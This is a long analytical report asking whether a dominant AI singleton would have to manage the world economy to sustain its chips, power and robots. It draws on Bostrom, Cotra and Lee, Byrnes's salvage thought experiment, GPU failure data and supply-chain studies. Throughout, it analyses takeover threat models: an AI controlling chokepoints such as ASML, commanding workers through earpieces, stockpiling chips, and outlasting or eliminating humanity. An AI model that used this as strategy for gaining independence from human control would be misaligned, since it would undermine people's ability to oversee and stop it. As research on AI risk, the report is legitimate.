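# Whether an AI Singleton Must Manage the Economy to Sustain Its Own Industrial Base

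## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and writers on artificial intelligence often use it for a scenario in which an AI gains such a lead that no state, company or rival machine can overrule it. The AI would still run on chips in data centres, draw electricity from power stations and act through robots and factories, all of which wear out. This equipment, together with everything needed to repair and replace it, makes up the AI's industrial base. Today the equipment comes from companies across the world, which buy from thousands of other companies. The question is whether such an AI would have to manage much of the economy in detail just to keep its own machines running.

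Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says a singleton's powers would include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and territorial allocation. These are a government's powers, and a government can tax steel without knowing how to make it. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine as possible singletons, and he thinks it a mistake to assume that all of them would micromanage. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and stay almost invisible in daily life. LessWrong's wiki entry *Singleton*, last updated in 2020, likewise says that a singleton need not micromanage everything in its domain and could allow many forms of organisation within strict limits.

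Bostrom's definition allows a singleton to intervene lightly, but he does not discuss where a machine singleton would get its chips. A machine that stops working when spare parts run out might not be able to intervene so lightly. The first power he lists, the ability to prevent threats to the singleton's existence, also applies to its suppliers. A supplier that could shut the AI down by withholding parts is such a threat, so a singleton needs either some hold over its suppliers or a way to do without them.

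A dominant AI might have three separate jobs: stopping rivals, keeping its own machines running, and running human society. The first requires surveillance and force, but perhaps little knowledge of industry. The third is optional, since a singleton could leave people to govern themselves or, as LessWrong's entry notes, obliterate the civilisation it took over. This report concerns only the second. Human rulers barely face this problem, because their bodies have much simpler needs than a data centre. In *Dreams of Autarky*, the economist Robin Hanson (1999) points out that human bodies need only water, air, food and a little heat to maintain and reproduce themselves.

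### Five ways to get a spare part

Suppose a cooling pump fails in one of the AI's data centres. Under detailed economic management, the AI has already decided, product by product, what the economy makes, how, and for whom. It has allotted steel to the pump works and copper to the firm that winds the motor, and made similar decisions for the steelworks, the copper mine and the makers of mining trucks. Its decisions cover the pump's upstream inputs, which are all the goods and services used to make it, directly or through other goods.

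The AI could instead make the pump in its own base, a vertically integrated set of mines, plants and machines that it operates directly, apart from the rest of the economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes the trade-off in *Total Nano Domination* (2008). In his example, a firm building better software still has to buy its chips from Intel and its power from the electric company. Building a chip plant and a power station as good as theirs would be very expensive, but the firm could then improve its chips and power supply itself.

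Or the AI could command the pump's makers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss an extreme version, in which an AI directs people with cameras and earpieces through each physical task. Command can turn into detailed management, and the test is how far up the supply chain the AI's decisions have to go. If the AI orders the pump works to deliver and leaves it to find its own steel, the AI has commanded one firm. But if the works can't find steel, and the AI has to command the steelworks and then the steelworks' suppliers, it has gradually become a planner.

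Buying or taxing requires much less of the AI. It pays for pumps, or requires manufacturers to hand over a share of their output, and people and firms in the rest of the economy work out how to produce the pumps. Bostrom already lists taxation among a singleton's powers.

The last way is to do without. In a January 2026 post on AI milestones, Cotra suggests that AIs could at first make more copies of themselves by distilling their software into smaller models, which need less hardware per copy, though she expects those gains to run out. Designers can also remove an awkward part from a product. A contributor to the discussion of *The economy is a graph not a pipeline* (2026), an essay on automated industry, notes that electric-car makers use stamped rigid conductors for many high-voltage parts because assembling flexible wiring still takes people. An AI that controlled the design of its own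 machines could remove many such parts.

### The dependence argument

The case that a singleton must manage the economy runs through four premises.

1. The AI's hardware must be continually replaced.
2. Replacing it draws on a large share of the world's industries.
3. Those industries will not supply it unless someone coordinates them in detail.
4. Only the AI could do so.

If all four hold, an AI that wants to last has to manage the economy in detail. The word "must" makes this conclusion harder to prove than to refute. One workable alternative is enough to refute it, but proving it requires ruling out an industrial base of the AI's own, command, trade and doing without, in every combination.

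The first premise is the safest. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, last about five to seven years, and adds that the electricity grid has countless parts that break and need replacing. At that rate, an AI with an evenly aged stock of chips would have to replace between 14 and 20 per cent of them every year to keep the stock the same size. The true rate may be lower, because companies often retire working chips when newer ones do the job more cheaply, whereas a singleton with no competitors could run its chips until they failed. A large store of spares would also help it last longer without new production. Both measures only delay the need for replacements, and thought experiments about machines left without people are mostly about how long that delay could last.

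Evidence on the second premise comes from supply-chain studies, which trace who makes what, and from input-output tables, the national accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. These sources can separate two quantities that the premise treats as one, namely how many industries an AI depends on and how much it needs from each. An AI's chips might depend on nearly every industry and still use a tiny fraction of what most of them produce. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, said it seemed very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support an AI from the rest of the economy. Her remark concerns the number of links and doesn't establish how large the linked industries would have to be. An AI would be unable to sustain itself on a small industrial base of its own only if it needed a wide variety of industries and their minimum scale was large.

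The third premise looks false at first sight, because the world makes chips today through companies buying from one another, without a central authority directing the supply chain. So the premise needs some account of why that arrangement would break down under a singleton. Suppliers might refuse to serve it, the takeover might wreck trade or kill the people who carried it on, or the AI might want far more hardware, far sooner, than ordinary purchasing would produce. Wartime and occupied economies are the closest historical evidence, since their governments needed output from companies that had planned to make other things, or had to work around enemies and shortages.

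Premise four claims both that no one else could do the coordinating and that the AI could. Economic theory and tests of AI systems running businesses bear on the second claim. The classic doubt about it is Friedrich Hayek's objection, which Acemoglu (2023) quotes in an essay on AI and central planning, that no single mind is ever given all the facts an economy runs on. If Hayek is right and the other three premises are true, the AI fails to manage the economy and its hardware decays. The dependence argument can show at most that survival would require detailed management, not that an AI could carry it out.

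### Where the argument could fail

The opposing case attacks premise two by claiming that the AI would need only a narrow industrial base of its own. Yudkowsky's version relies on molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. He argues that this would turn the environment into an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts, and that a factory that can also build solar cells can power itself. Much of the supply chain would then be unnecessary. He also calls self-replicating nanotechnology a very advanced capability that no one gets immediately, so his argument is about where technology might end up and doesn't cover an AI that takes power while still running on chips from Taiwan.

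*The economy is a graph not a pipeline* proposes something closer to present industry, a core of automated mining and manufacturing that builds its own machines. Its growth would be limited by raw materials, the speed of its equipment and whatever it still had to buy from outside, "like semiconductors or rare earths". That exception is minor for a mining business but enormous for an AI, because semiconductors are what the AI's industrial base exists to supply. The essay therefore describes a base that still depends on trade, including for the item that is hardest to make.

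A critic in the discussion doubts that even this core could be separated from the wider economy. He argues that almost everything lies within three steps of steel, concrete, copper wire or some other staple, so a self-contained core would have to make nearly all the staples at prices comparable to everyone else's, and would need to be at least the size of a large country's economy. The reply is that it would still be much smaller than today's manufacturing, most of which serves consumers. Matching others' prices also matters less for a singleton than for a company. A company that makes its own copper wire at five times the market price goes bankrupt, but a singleton with no rivals could accept the extra labour and energy and the slower growth, and might consider the security worth it.

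Hanson's older objection needs the same adjustment. He argues that futurists habitually expect too much autarky, or economic independence. Small groups that trade with everyone, he says, stay far more capable than small groups that don't. He grants that high levels of autarky are physically possible but questions whether people will choose them once they see what they would lose. His examples are mostly groups that are free to trade and would lose by stopping. A singleton that feared its suppliers would weigh those losses against the threat to its survival.

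How independent an AI's industrial base can be depends on its closure, the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. The last few per cent may be the hardest. Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, warns that making the final 1 per cent, the outside parts that engineers call "vitamins", might create more dependencies than it removes, as when a machine for making one difficult component needs difficult components of its own. He adds that no good theory gives the minimum complexity of a closed system, so nobody can rule one out in theory. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which considers machine industry in space, treats dependence on human-controlled resources as a matter of degree that can fall as closure rises. An AI might therefore need the rest of the economy in its first decade and hardly at all in its fifth, so any answer to the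 main question has to name the period it covers.

A third answer is that the supply chain is broad but the AI doesn't have to coordinate it. Others can keep doing so, as they do now, while the AI buys, taxes or controls a few things that matter. The obvious candidates are chokepoints, which are inputs with few suppliers and no ready substitute. Whoever controls a chokepoint controls the production that needs it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists several in AI hardware: the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, made by the Dutch company ASML; advanced chip manufacture, by the Taiwanese company TSMC; and high-bandwidth memory, made by a small group of Korean and American firms.

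According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a chokepoint's strength depends on market share and also on the cost of switching suppliers, the time it takes to qualify a new one, the size of inventories and the time needed to build new capacity. Over longer periods, buyers respond to restrictions by stockpiling, finding substitutes and building rival plants. A government that imposes export controls usually has to accept this, whereas a singleton could forbid the rival plants. But a chokepoint only gives its holder the power to block production. An AI that controlled every ASML machine could halt the world's advanced chip production immediately, but to get any chips it would still need many other firms to do their work well.

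Those firms also have tacit knowledge that the AI may lack, meaning know-how that workers use but that has not been written down. AI Impacts describes much of the knowledge behind advanced chips as local and illegible, passed on through apprenticeship and experience. This is an obstacle to the AI running its own industrial base, where it would have to know everything itself. It is somewhat less of an obstacle to commanding the firms, since a skilled worker can carry out an order that the AI could not have spelled out. It is hardly an obstacle to buying from them, since the knowledge stays with the people who have it.

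### Self-sufficient AI

This question is often mixed up with whether an AI could outlast humanity. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, along with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep copying itself without limit even if all humans died at once. The definition requires deployment as well as ability, so AIs capable of running power stations would not qualify if people still ran the stations and there were too few robots to take over. Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not to exist within ten years, while Lee thinks that is very unlikely.

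This is a stricter condition than dominance. Cotra says that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. Extinction is different, because an AI that killed its maintainers before it could replace them would also destroy itself. *The Sociable* draws the same distinction in its summary of a report by RAND, an American research institute. The summary lists the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers as one of four things necessary for AI to pose a true extinction threat.

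Cotra's definition also requires growth, which the main question does not. An AI that replaced every worn-out chip but never added more would sustain its industrial base without meeting the definition.

In another 2026 post, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides AI's progress toward independence from humans into stages. She applies them to AI production, meaning the whole stack of chips, chip plants, plant equipment and power stations. AIs reach adequacy when removing all the humans would no longer cut output to zero, even if the AIs then performed badly. They reach parity when removing the AIs would hurt output more than removing the humans, and supremacy when output would rise without the humans. An AI could become dominant before any of these stages. It would then depend on human labor for some time, possibly years, and during that period it could use either command or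 trade to get nearly everything it uses.

Cotra's test for adequacy covers who does the work but not how much work there is, so reaching adequacy would not settle how much of the economy the AI has to manage. A self-sufficient AI might run on a compact industrial base in one desert, or it might equally need robots in ten thousand mines and plants on every continent, making most of what industry makes today. If one AI directed all of those plants, it would be managing an economy in detail on a scale that no human government has attempted, with no people left to buy from.

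## Thought experiments about machines left without people

Some writers have examined AI's dependence on people by imagining an extreme case in which everyone is gone but the machines remain. With nobody left to pay, tax or command, an AI would have only its existing hardware and whatever it could make for itself. The outcome would then depend on how long the hardware lasts and how long the AI takes to learn to replace it. Neither length of time depends on how the people disappeared.

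AI Impacts argues that an AI that removed all humans would doom itself. No one would repair the grid or make new chips, and the engineers' unwritten knowledge would be gone, so the AI would gradually lose the working machines it had inherited.

AI Impacts grants that a sufficiently capable AI might work out the missing steps, but holds that it could be confident of this only after trying everything, and that until then it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robot hands as good as human ones would greatly reduce this risk but not eliminate it, since most people have good hands and still find a new trade hard to learn.

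AI Impacts argues that people would notice if an AI practised running industry before it had to do without them, because an AI making semiconductors is much easier to spot than one hiding its aims. The AI might instead persuade or enslave people with the skills until it had learned them, but it would need all the relevant people to cooperate, and there are many of them scattered across the world.

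Both replies assume that the AI still has to hide or bargain. A singleton could openly run practice plants for thirty years while the old suppliers kept working, and dismiss those suppliers only after its own plants had managed without help. The argument therefore gives a dominant AI a strong reason not to cut itself off early, but it is only a weak reason to believe that the AI could never do so. It also applies only to an AI with long-term goals, as AI Impacts acknowledges, because an AI without them might not care whether its chips last.

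A commenter on AI Impacts' post complained that an AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question was how many. The commenter thought the post didn't help answer that question because it never considered the problems from the point of view of an AI trying to solve them.

### Salvage

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described one such thought experiment in an online exchange with a critic. He supposes that everyone dies at once, leaving one AI, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip. The chip draws its power from a solar panel, and the AI has two remote-controlled robots. Each time a robot scavenges another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from scrap and repair one another.

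Byrnes expects the AI to find decent chips in every house on the street, and hundreds of millions more in the big data centres. He says solar cells can work for 30 years and GPUs reportedly last for decades. An AI that couldn't get new chips would keep the old ones cool and free of dust. Its robots could be crude at first. Students have built fingerless ones for about $20,000 that can vacuum and make coffee under remote control. Byrnes grants that the AI would need a long time before it could run a semiconductor supply chain, but thinks it would have the time.

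Byrnes's critic had claimed that such robots and solar-powered chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Byrnes asked what exactly would break. The critic named the power generators, saying that grids would collapse within days and the AI would lose electricity within two weeks. Byrnes answered that he had put a solar panel in the story for this reason. The critic, who had missed that detail, conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

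Byrnes and the critic therefore disagreed about whether the AI's electricity comes through the grid. Behind this was a disagreement about how many chips the AI needs in order to think. The critic expects the first AIs capable of this to use far more computing power than Byrnes expects, and an AI that fills a data centre can't run on panels that two robots have carried home. The critic had also estimated that any recovery would take at least 300 to 3,000 years, because easily reached resources are scarcer now and the surviving AI would have very little computing power. Neither offered measurements. The critic's two-week figure came from internet discussion threads, and Byrnes gave no source for chips that last for decades.

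### How fast the chips fail

Failure figures published by companies that run large clusters settle part of the argument, but they need careful reading, because a chip can leave service for reasons that wouldn't matter to an AI with no replacements. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the blogger Sean Goedecke traces the popular claim that these chips last three years at most to an anonymous Google engineer who was probably giving a paid interview. He counters it with two companies' claims about their own hardware. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server built on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

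The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs over nearly seven years. About 22 per cent of them failed at least once, through either an uncorrectable memory error or a loss of contact with the host computer. Failure rates varied with position in the cabinet, which Goedecke attributes to cooling, since the cold air entered at the bottom. In the bottom cage, more than 95 per cent of GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival was still above 90 per cent for the lowest-placed GPUs in that cage, but only above 60 per cent for the highest-placed. For those warmer chips, this implies losses of under 2 per cent a year at first and about 14 per cent a year later, so a failure rate measured on young chips can badly underestimate the rate for old ones.

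Records for newer chips are short, and they mostly count interruptions to a training run. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 Nvidia B200 chips in a cluster that Lablup ran with four other companies. It lists 17 failure events in 55 days, a rate of about 22 events per 100 chips per year. That is a small sample, and few of the events clearly meant a dead chip. Ten were errors logged by the chip's driver software, and Nvidia's prescribed remedy for each is a reset, a reboot or a restart. Most of the others were less specific problems, such as slow performance.

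The same report cites Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100 chips, a rate of 17 per cent per chip per year from all causes. Two informal web pages give estimates for chip failures alone. *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers* gives a rate of about 9 per cent a year. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* gives 6.1 per cent, counting only the 148 interruptions that Meta blamed on a faulty GPU, and includes a guess that about half of those chips needed replacing.

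Meta's more recent figures are better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server held eight GPUs, that is roughly 10 per cent per chip per year. Faults in the GPUs' memory and processors caused a little under a third of these interruptions, or about 3 per cent per chip per year. The rate improved partly because people removed misbehaving chips from the job.

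The share of these failures that are permanent varies widely between operators. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, and 73 per cent in a separate study of 256 GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of a hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month. The vendor had to repair many of these failures, and an AI without people would have no vendor.

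An undamaged chip can become unusable if nobody attends to it. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days and found that several kinds of error persist until somebody resets the chip or reboots its server. One memory error lasted 17 days because no monitoring had prompted a reset. Resetting chips is the easiest of a technician's jobs for an AI to take over because it needs only software and a power switch, whereas replacing a failed cooling fan requires a robot and a spare fan.

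### A million chips with no replacements

Suppose an AI starts with 1,000,000 chips, and each year a fraction f of the chips still working fails for good. After t years it has 1,000,000 × (1 − f)^t left.

| Chips failing each year | Working after 5 years | Working after 20 years | Time for the fleet to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 859,000 | 544,000 | 22 years 9 months |
| 9% | 624,000 | 152,000 | 7 years 4 months |
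| 20% | 328,000 | 11,500 | 3 years 1 month |

The bottom row is roughly what would happen if every incident in Lablup's record had destroyed a chip, so it is probably too pessimistic for young hardware. The 9 per cent row comes from the Llama 3 run and likely still counts some chips that a reset would have fixed. The top row matches Meta's newer figures. All three rows use a constant failure rate, but Titan's record suggests that the rate would rise as the chips aged, so the 20-year column is the least reliable.

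Losing half its chips is a disaster for an AI only if it needs more than half of them. An AI that started with one million chips and could get by on 100,000 would last 24 years if 9 per cent failed each year, and 10 years if 20 per cent did. Salvage extends this by less than one might expect, because the same share of a larger fleet fails each year. At 9 per cent, starting with ten million chips adds 24 years, and starting with a hundred million adds another 24.

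Leaving most of the chips switched off would help much more. An AI that ran 100,000 chips and stored the other 900,000 would use up only 9,000 a year, so its spares would last a century if stored chips did not deteriorate. They surely would to some extent, so a century is an upper limit. If running the chips cooler and under lighter loads also cut the annual failure rate from 9 to 4.5 per cent, the time it takes half the chips to fail would double to about 15 years. A gain of that size is plausible, because Titan's coolest GPUs were far more reliable than its warmest.

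*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the salvage idea on a small scale. The researchers built a cluster from second-hand CPUs, memory, motherboards and 128 V100s, a chip three generations older than the B200. They ran language models on it for a year and logged 58 incidents, 50 of which they cleared with resets. The other eight required replacing five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The test shows that old chips can do useful work, but the researchers had stress-tested the GPUs first and rejected the weak ones, and they could buy replacements for parts that failed.

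Two details of that experiment count against Byrnes. Seven of the eight devices that failed were not GPUs, so a calculation that tracks only GPUs overstates how long complete machines would last, unless the AI salvages everything else in proportion. The old chips also used about forty times as much electricity per word as current hardware does when running a model with 70 billion parameters, which would be a serious problem for an AI that depends on scavenged solar panels.

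Still, the measurements support Byrnes on the chips, since they don't suggest that most would fail within weeks or months if they had power and cooling. His critic has a stronger case about the grid, and an AI that depends on it could lose everything while nearly all its chips still worked. Nobody has comparable records for the robots. The whole salvage plan depends on them, and their motors and joints can wear out.

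### Cotra and Lee on the people AI needs

The other unknown is how long an AI would take to learn production. The fullest recent discussion is the 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee, which rests entirely on judgment. Cotra has written that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and she thinks it more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

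Lee and Cotra differ mainly about robots. Lee has reported on self-driving cars and on the company Starship's wheeled delivery robots, which six years ago seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, although Lee can't think of any major technical breakthrough they lacked. He expects 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid robot that can do what a person does and a workforce of 100 million or a billion of them. Cotra leans towards thinking that today's humanoid robots, which companies already make by the thousand, are held back more by poor control software than by poor bodies. If so, better AI would make the existing bodies useful straight away.

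Lee also worries about repair, because a robot that returns to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor will never pay for itself. But he adds that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could tolerate weekly breakdowns and keep repairing or replacing them. This is close to Byrnes's picture of robots repairing robots. An AI that needed so few robots could use ones that would bankrupt a company, for as long as it could find the parts.

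Lee proposes his own thought experiment to show how much chipmaking depends on know-how. Everyone employed in the semiconductor industry vanishes, while the machines, the textbooks and the rest of humanity remain. He says it would quite possibly take decades to get the chip plants running again, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that keep one particular machine from malfunctioning. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that a generally intelligent AI could do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Whether AI can capture such knowledge is a question for economic theory as well as engineering, but Lee's estimate can be compared with how quickly existing chips would decay in the meantime.

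If "decades" means twenty years, an AI that lost 3 per cent of its chips a year would still have more than half of its million when the plants reopened. At 9 per cent it would have 152,000, enough for an AI that had planned for scarcity. At 20 per cent it would have 11,500, and the attempt might well collapse before it succeeded. So even if Lee is right about tacit knowledge, losing the workforce would be fatal only if chips failed at a high rate or the AI needed a large number of them. Compared with Byrnes's case, Lee's has the advantage that billions of people are still there to help, and the disadvantage that they have to learn the trade at human speed.

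Cotra also considers weaker milestones, in which some people remain. She asks Lee whether a thousand unskilled people, taking directions through earpieces, could sustain an AI population. Lee agrees that this kind of arrangement could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks it would take far more than a thousand people, though, because they would have to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect fibres, and be at the mine in Chile if a resource comes from there. He guesses tens of millions, then says he doesn't know whether it is millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra explains that she was picturing thousands of people filling the gaps among millions of robots, but Lee doesn't believe that would be enough either.

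Cotra and Lee are closer on the present day. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Neither bases the figure on a count. Cotra says she wants a detailed map of AI production showing how many people, machines and power plants it takes, and would like to track the number over time.

### Needing people and directing them

The failure records and the thought experiments support the first premise of the dependence argument, that an AI's hardware must be continually replaced. But they suggest that, although five to seven years is a fair planning figure for a company that wants current chips, a careful AI with modest needs and a large store of chips might go for decades before it had to make or buy one. They also make it very likely that an AI taking power soon would need human labour at first, in large amounts and in many places.

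In Byrnes's world and in the one AI Impacts describes, the AI must organise all production itself only because everyone else who could do it has gone. These thought experiments therefore can't show that the AI would have to direct the labour it needs product by product. A singleton that leaves people alive has suppliers, who have suppliers of their own. If it fears the fate AI Impacts describes, the obvious precaution is to keep those people alive and at work, which it could do by paying them.

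The example of workers with earpieces comes closest to detailed control, but even there the AI controls the workers' movements rather than the economy. An AI could guide every turn of a spanner in a power station and still leave the number of spanners the world makes to the market. Detailed economic management would involve decisions such as setting steel quotas for every country, which an AI could do without ever speaking to a steelworker.

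To keep a million chips running at a 9 per cent failure rate, an AI would need 90,000 new ones a year. Nvidia alone shipped more than 3 million GPUs to data centres in 2023, according to a figure cited by Cao and colleagues. The AI would therefore need at most about 3 per cent of that number each year, or 7 per cent at the worst failure rate in the table. Nvidia and its suppliers made those chips without anyone planning the world's output of copper or steel for them, so an AI could order 90,000 without planning it either.

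## What supply-chain studies show about chips, power and robots

An order for 90,000 accelerators, the class of chips that includes Nvidia's GPUs, creates work for hundreds of other companies. Nvidia designs its chips and pays others to make them. In the interview *On the Economics, Geopolitics and Technological Challenges of AI*, Miller (2025), who wrote *Chip War*, puts Taiwan's share of the GPUs used for AI at 99 per cent. Taiwan's plants depend on machines, chemicals and wafers from Japan, Europe and the United States. The dependence argument's second premise is that replacing the hardware draws on a large share of the world's industries. Whether that is true depends on how many steps this chain has and how large each one has to be.

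### From quartz to a data centre

The chip supply chain starts with quartz. Furnaces heat it with carbon to make crude silicon, and chemical plants purify the silicon into polysilicon. Only a few companies, among them Wacker in Germany and Hemlock in the United States, sell polysilicon pure enough for advanced chips. Wafer makers melt it in crucibles of very pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. They then pull a large single crystal from the melt and saw it into wafers. Five companies, led by Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, make most of the world's wafers.

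At the chip plant, machines build up the circuits one layer at a time. ASML's *Strategic report*, from the company's annual report for 2025, describes the cycle:

1. Machines deposit a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer.
2. They coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer.
3. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the resist.
4. Baking and developing fix the pattern.
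5. Reactive gases etch away the excess material.
6. For some layers, a beam of ions changes the silicon's electrical properties.
7. Machines strip off the remaining resist.

The plant repeats this for every layer. Turning a wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

Few companies can supply the equipment for each step. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan sell most of the deposition and etching machines, and a few Japanese chemical companies dominate the market for advanced photoresist. The plant also needs a lot of ordinary industry around it. According to *The Silicon Leash*, an online essay about why a superintelligent AI would need people, an advanced plant uses 2 to 10 million gallons of ultrapure water a day and hundreds of specialty chemicals, costs $20 billion to $40 billion, and takes three to five years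 to build.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins the memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. The package sits on a small board whose insulating film comes almost entirely from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. Test machines, mostly from Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States, pick out the faulty chips. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn fit the working chips into servers, along with power supplies, network equipment and cooling. This last step is the easiest to replace because many companies can assemble a server.

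### Inside the lithography machine

The narrowest chokepoint is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only ASML makes. Inside it, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, striking each one twice to turn it into a plasma that emits EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. The mirror system, made by the German company Zeiss, has more than 35,000 parts, according to the research firm TrendForce. The laser comes from another German company, TRUMPF (2025), which says its newest model has more than 450,000 parts.

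*The Silicon Leash* supports its case with the claim that ASML needs more than 5,000 suppliers. ASML does report 5,100, but only about 900 of them provide the parts and modules that make up its products. The rest sell it things that don't go into the machines. But the 900 are only the first tier. TRUMPF counts as one supplier, however many companies make its 450,000 parts.

ASML buys about 80 per cent of its bill of materials from suppliers, and many parts have only one source. Zeiss is its sole supplier of optics, and ASML warns investors that it would effectively have to stop production if Zeiss stopped for a long period. An AI could therefore control EUV production by watching ASML and Zeiss, but to replace that production it would have to reproduce the expertise of both companies and of the laser supplier TRUMPF.

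EUV lithography took decades to develop. According to ASML's *Making EUV*, a company history, a Dutch professor projected the Netherlands' first EUV images in 1990, and ASML began its programme in 1997. It shipped its first system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. Someone with the finished design could copy the machine in less than the 21 years ASML took, but China's attempt to build its own chip industry suggests that copying is also slow.

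A singleton would start with the lithography machines that already exist, which last a long time. ASML estimates that about 95 per cent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. They need constant attention, and the company employs around 10,000 people to support its customers. But the AI would not need many machines. A standard wafer holds about 60 chips of the largest size that a lithography machine can print. If half of them fail, making 90,000 good chips takes 3,000 wafers. If each wafer goes through an EUV machine 25 times, the total is 75,000 passes. ASML rates one current model at 220 wafers an hour, so a single machine could do a year's work in 341 hours, or about two weeks. An accelerator with two large processor chips would double that time, and the memory would add more.

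So the AI needs very little of the industry's output. However, each step in the supply chain has a minimum size. The AI can't build a fiftieth of an EUV machine, for example, or keep a fiftieth of Zeiss. An AI with its own industrial base would have to meet nearly all of these minimums to get even a small supply of chips.

### The price of a national chain

Governments have asked a similar question about their own countries. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, and Boston Consulting Group estimated that giving every major region its own complete chip supply chain would take at least $1 trillion in upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 per cent. The estimate predates the AI boom. *The Silicon Leash* puts worldwide chip revenue in 2024 at $656 billion, so $1 trillion is about a year and a half of the industry's sales.

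Miller gives a more recent but much narrower figure, saying that it costs about 30 per cent more to make chips in the United States than in Taiwan. This is the cost of moving only one step of the supply chain, because an American plant still buys its EUV machines from the Netherlands and much of its photoresist from Japan.

Neither figure fits a singleton well. The 2021 estimate covers several parallel chains that together make every kind of chip the world uses. An AI would need only one chain and a few kinds of chip, so its cost would probably be lower. But both figures are based on the assumption that know-how can be bought at a known price, which is true only while the people who have it are willing to sell. If they are, an AI that could tax the world could afford a cost of this size.

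### Power

Supplying electricity takes far more material than making chips but fewer rare skills. Solar panels, like chips, start from polysilicon, but of a lower purity. The International Energy Agency found in 2022 that China had more than 80 per cent of the capacity at every stage of making the panels. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. Large transformers, which step the grid's high voltage down for a data centre, need copper windings, insulating oil and a special grade of steel. In recent years buyers have often waited two to four years for one.

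The quantities are again small next to world production. A million accelerators, with their servers and cooling, might draw 1.5 gigawatts. Solar panels in a sunny place deliver about a fifth of their rated power on average, so the AI would need 7.5 gigawatts of panels, compared with the roughly 600 gigawatts the world installed in 2024. If the panels last 30 years, the AI would need to replace a quarter of a gigawatt a year.

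Running through 16 hours without sun would take 24 million kilowatt-hours of batteries. That is a little over 1 per cent of the world's annual battery production, which *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, puts at 2 billion kilowatt-hours. Cloudy weeks would raise the requirement, but an AI could also slow its chips down in bad weather. Power looks like a much weaker reason than chips for an AI to take charge of the economy.

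### Robots

Denain and Rivière ask how fast the world could build robots if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They look at how fast robot production is growing and how much past demand shocks, such as wars, sped up the production of other goods. Separately, they estimate how long factories take to build and which robot components would run out first.

For the components, they divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one robot, assuming that robots get all of it. For example, a humanoid in their parts list has six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that lowers the speed and increases the turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb.

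| Component | Humanoids a year that current output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Factories make enough of most components, including cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring, to build ten or even a hundred times as many robots as today. The supply of precision reducers limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, around 30 times the 16,000 that companies built in 2025.

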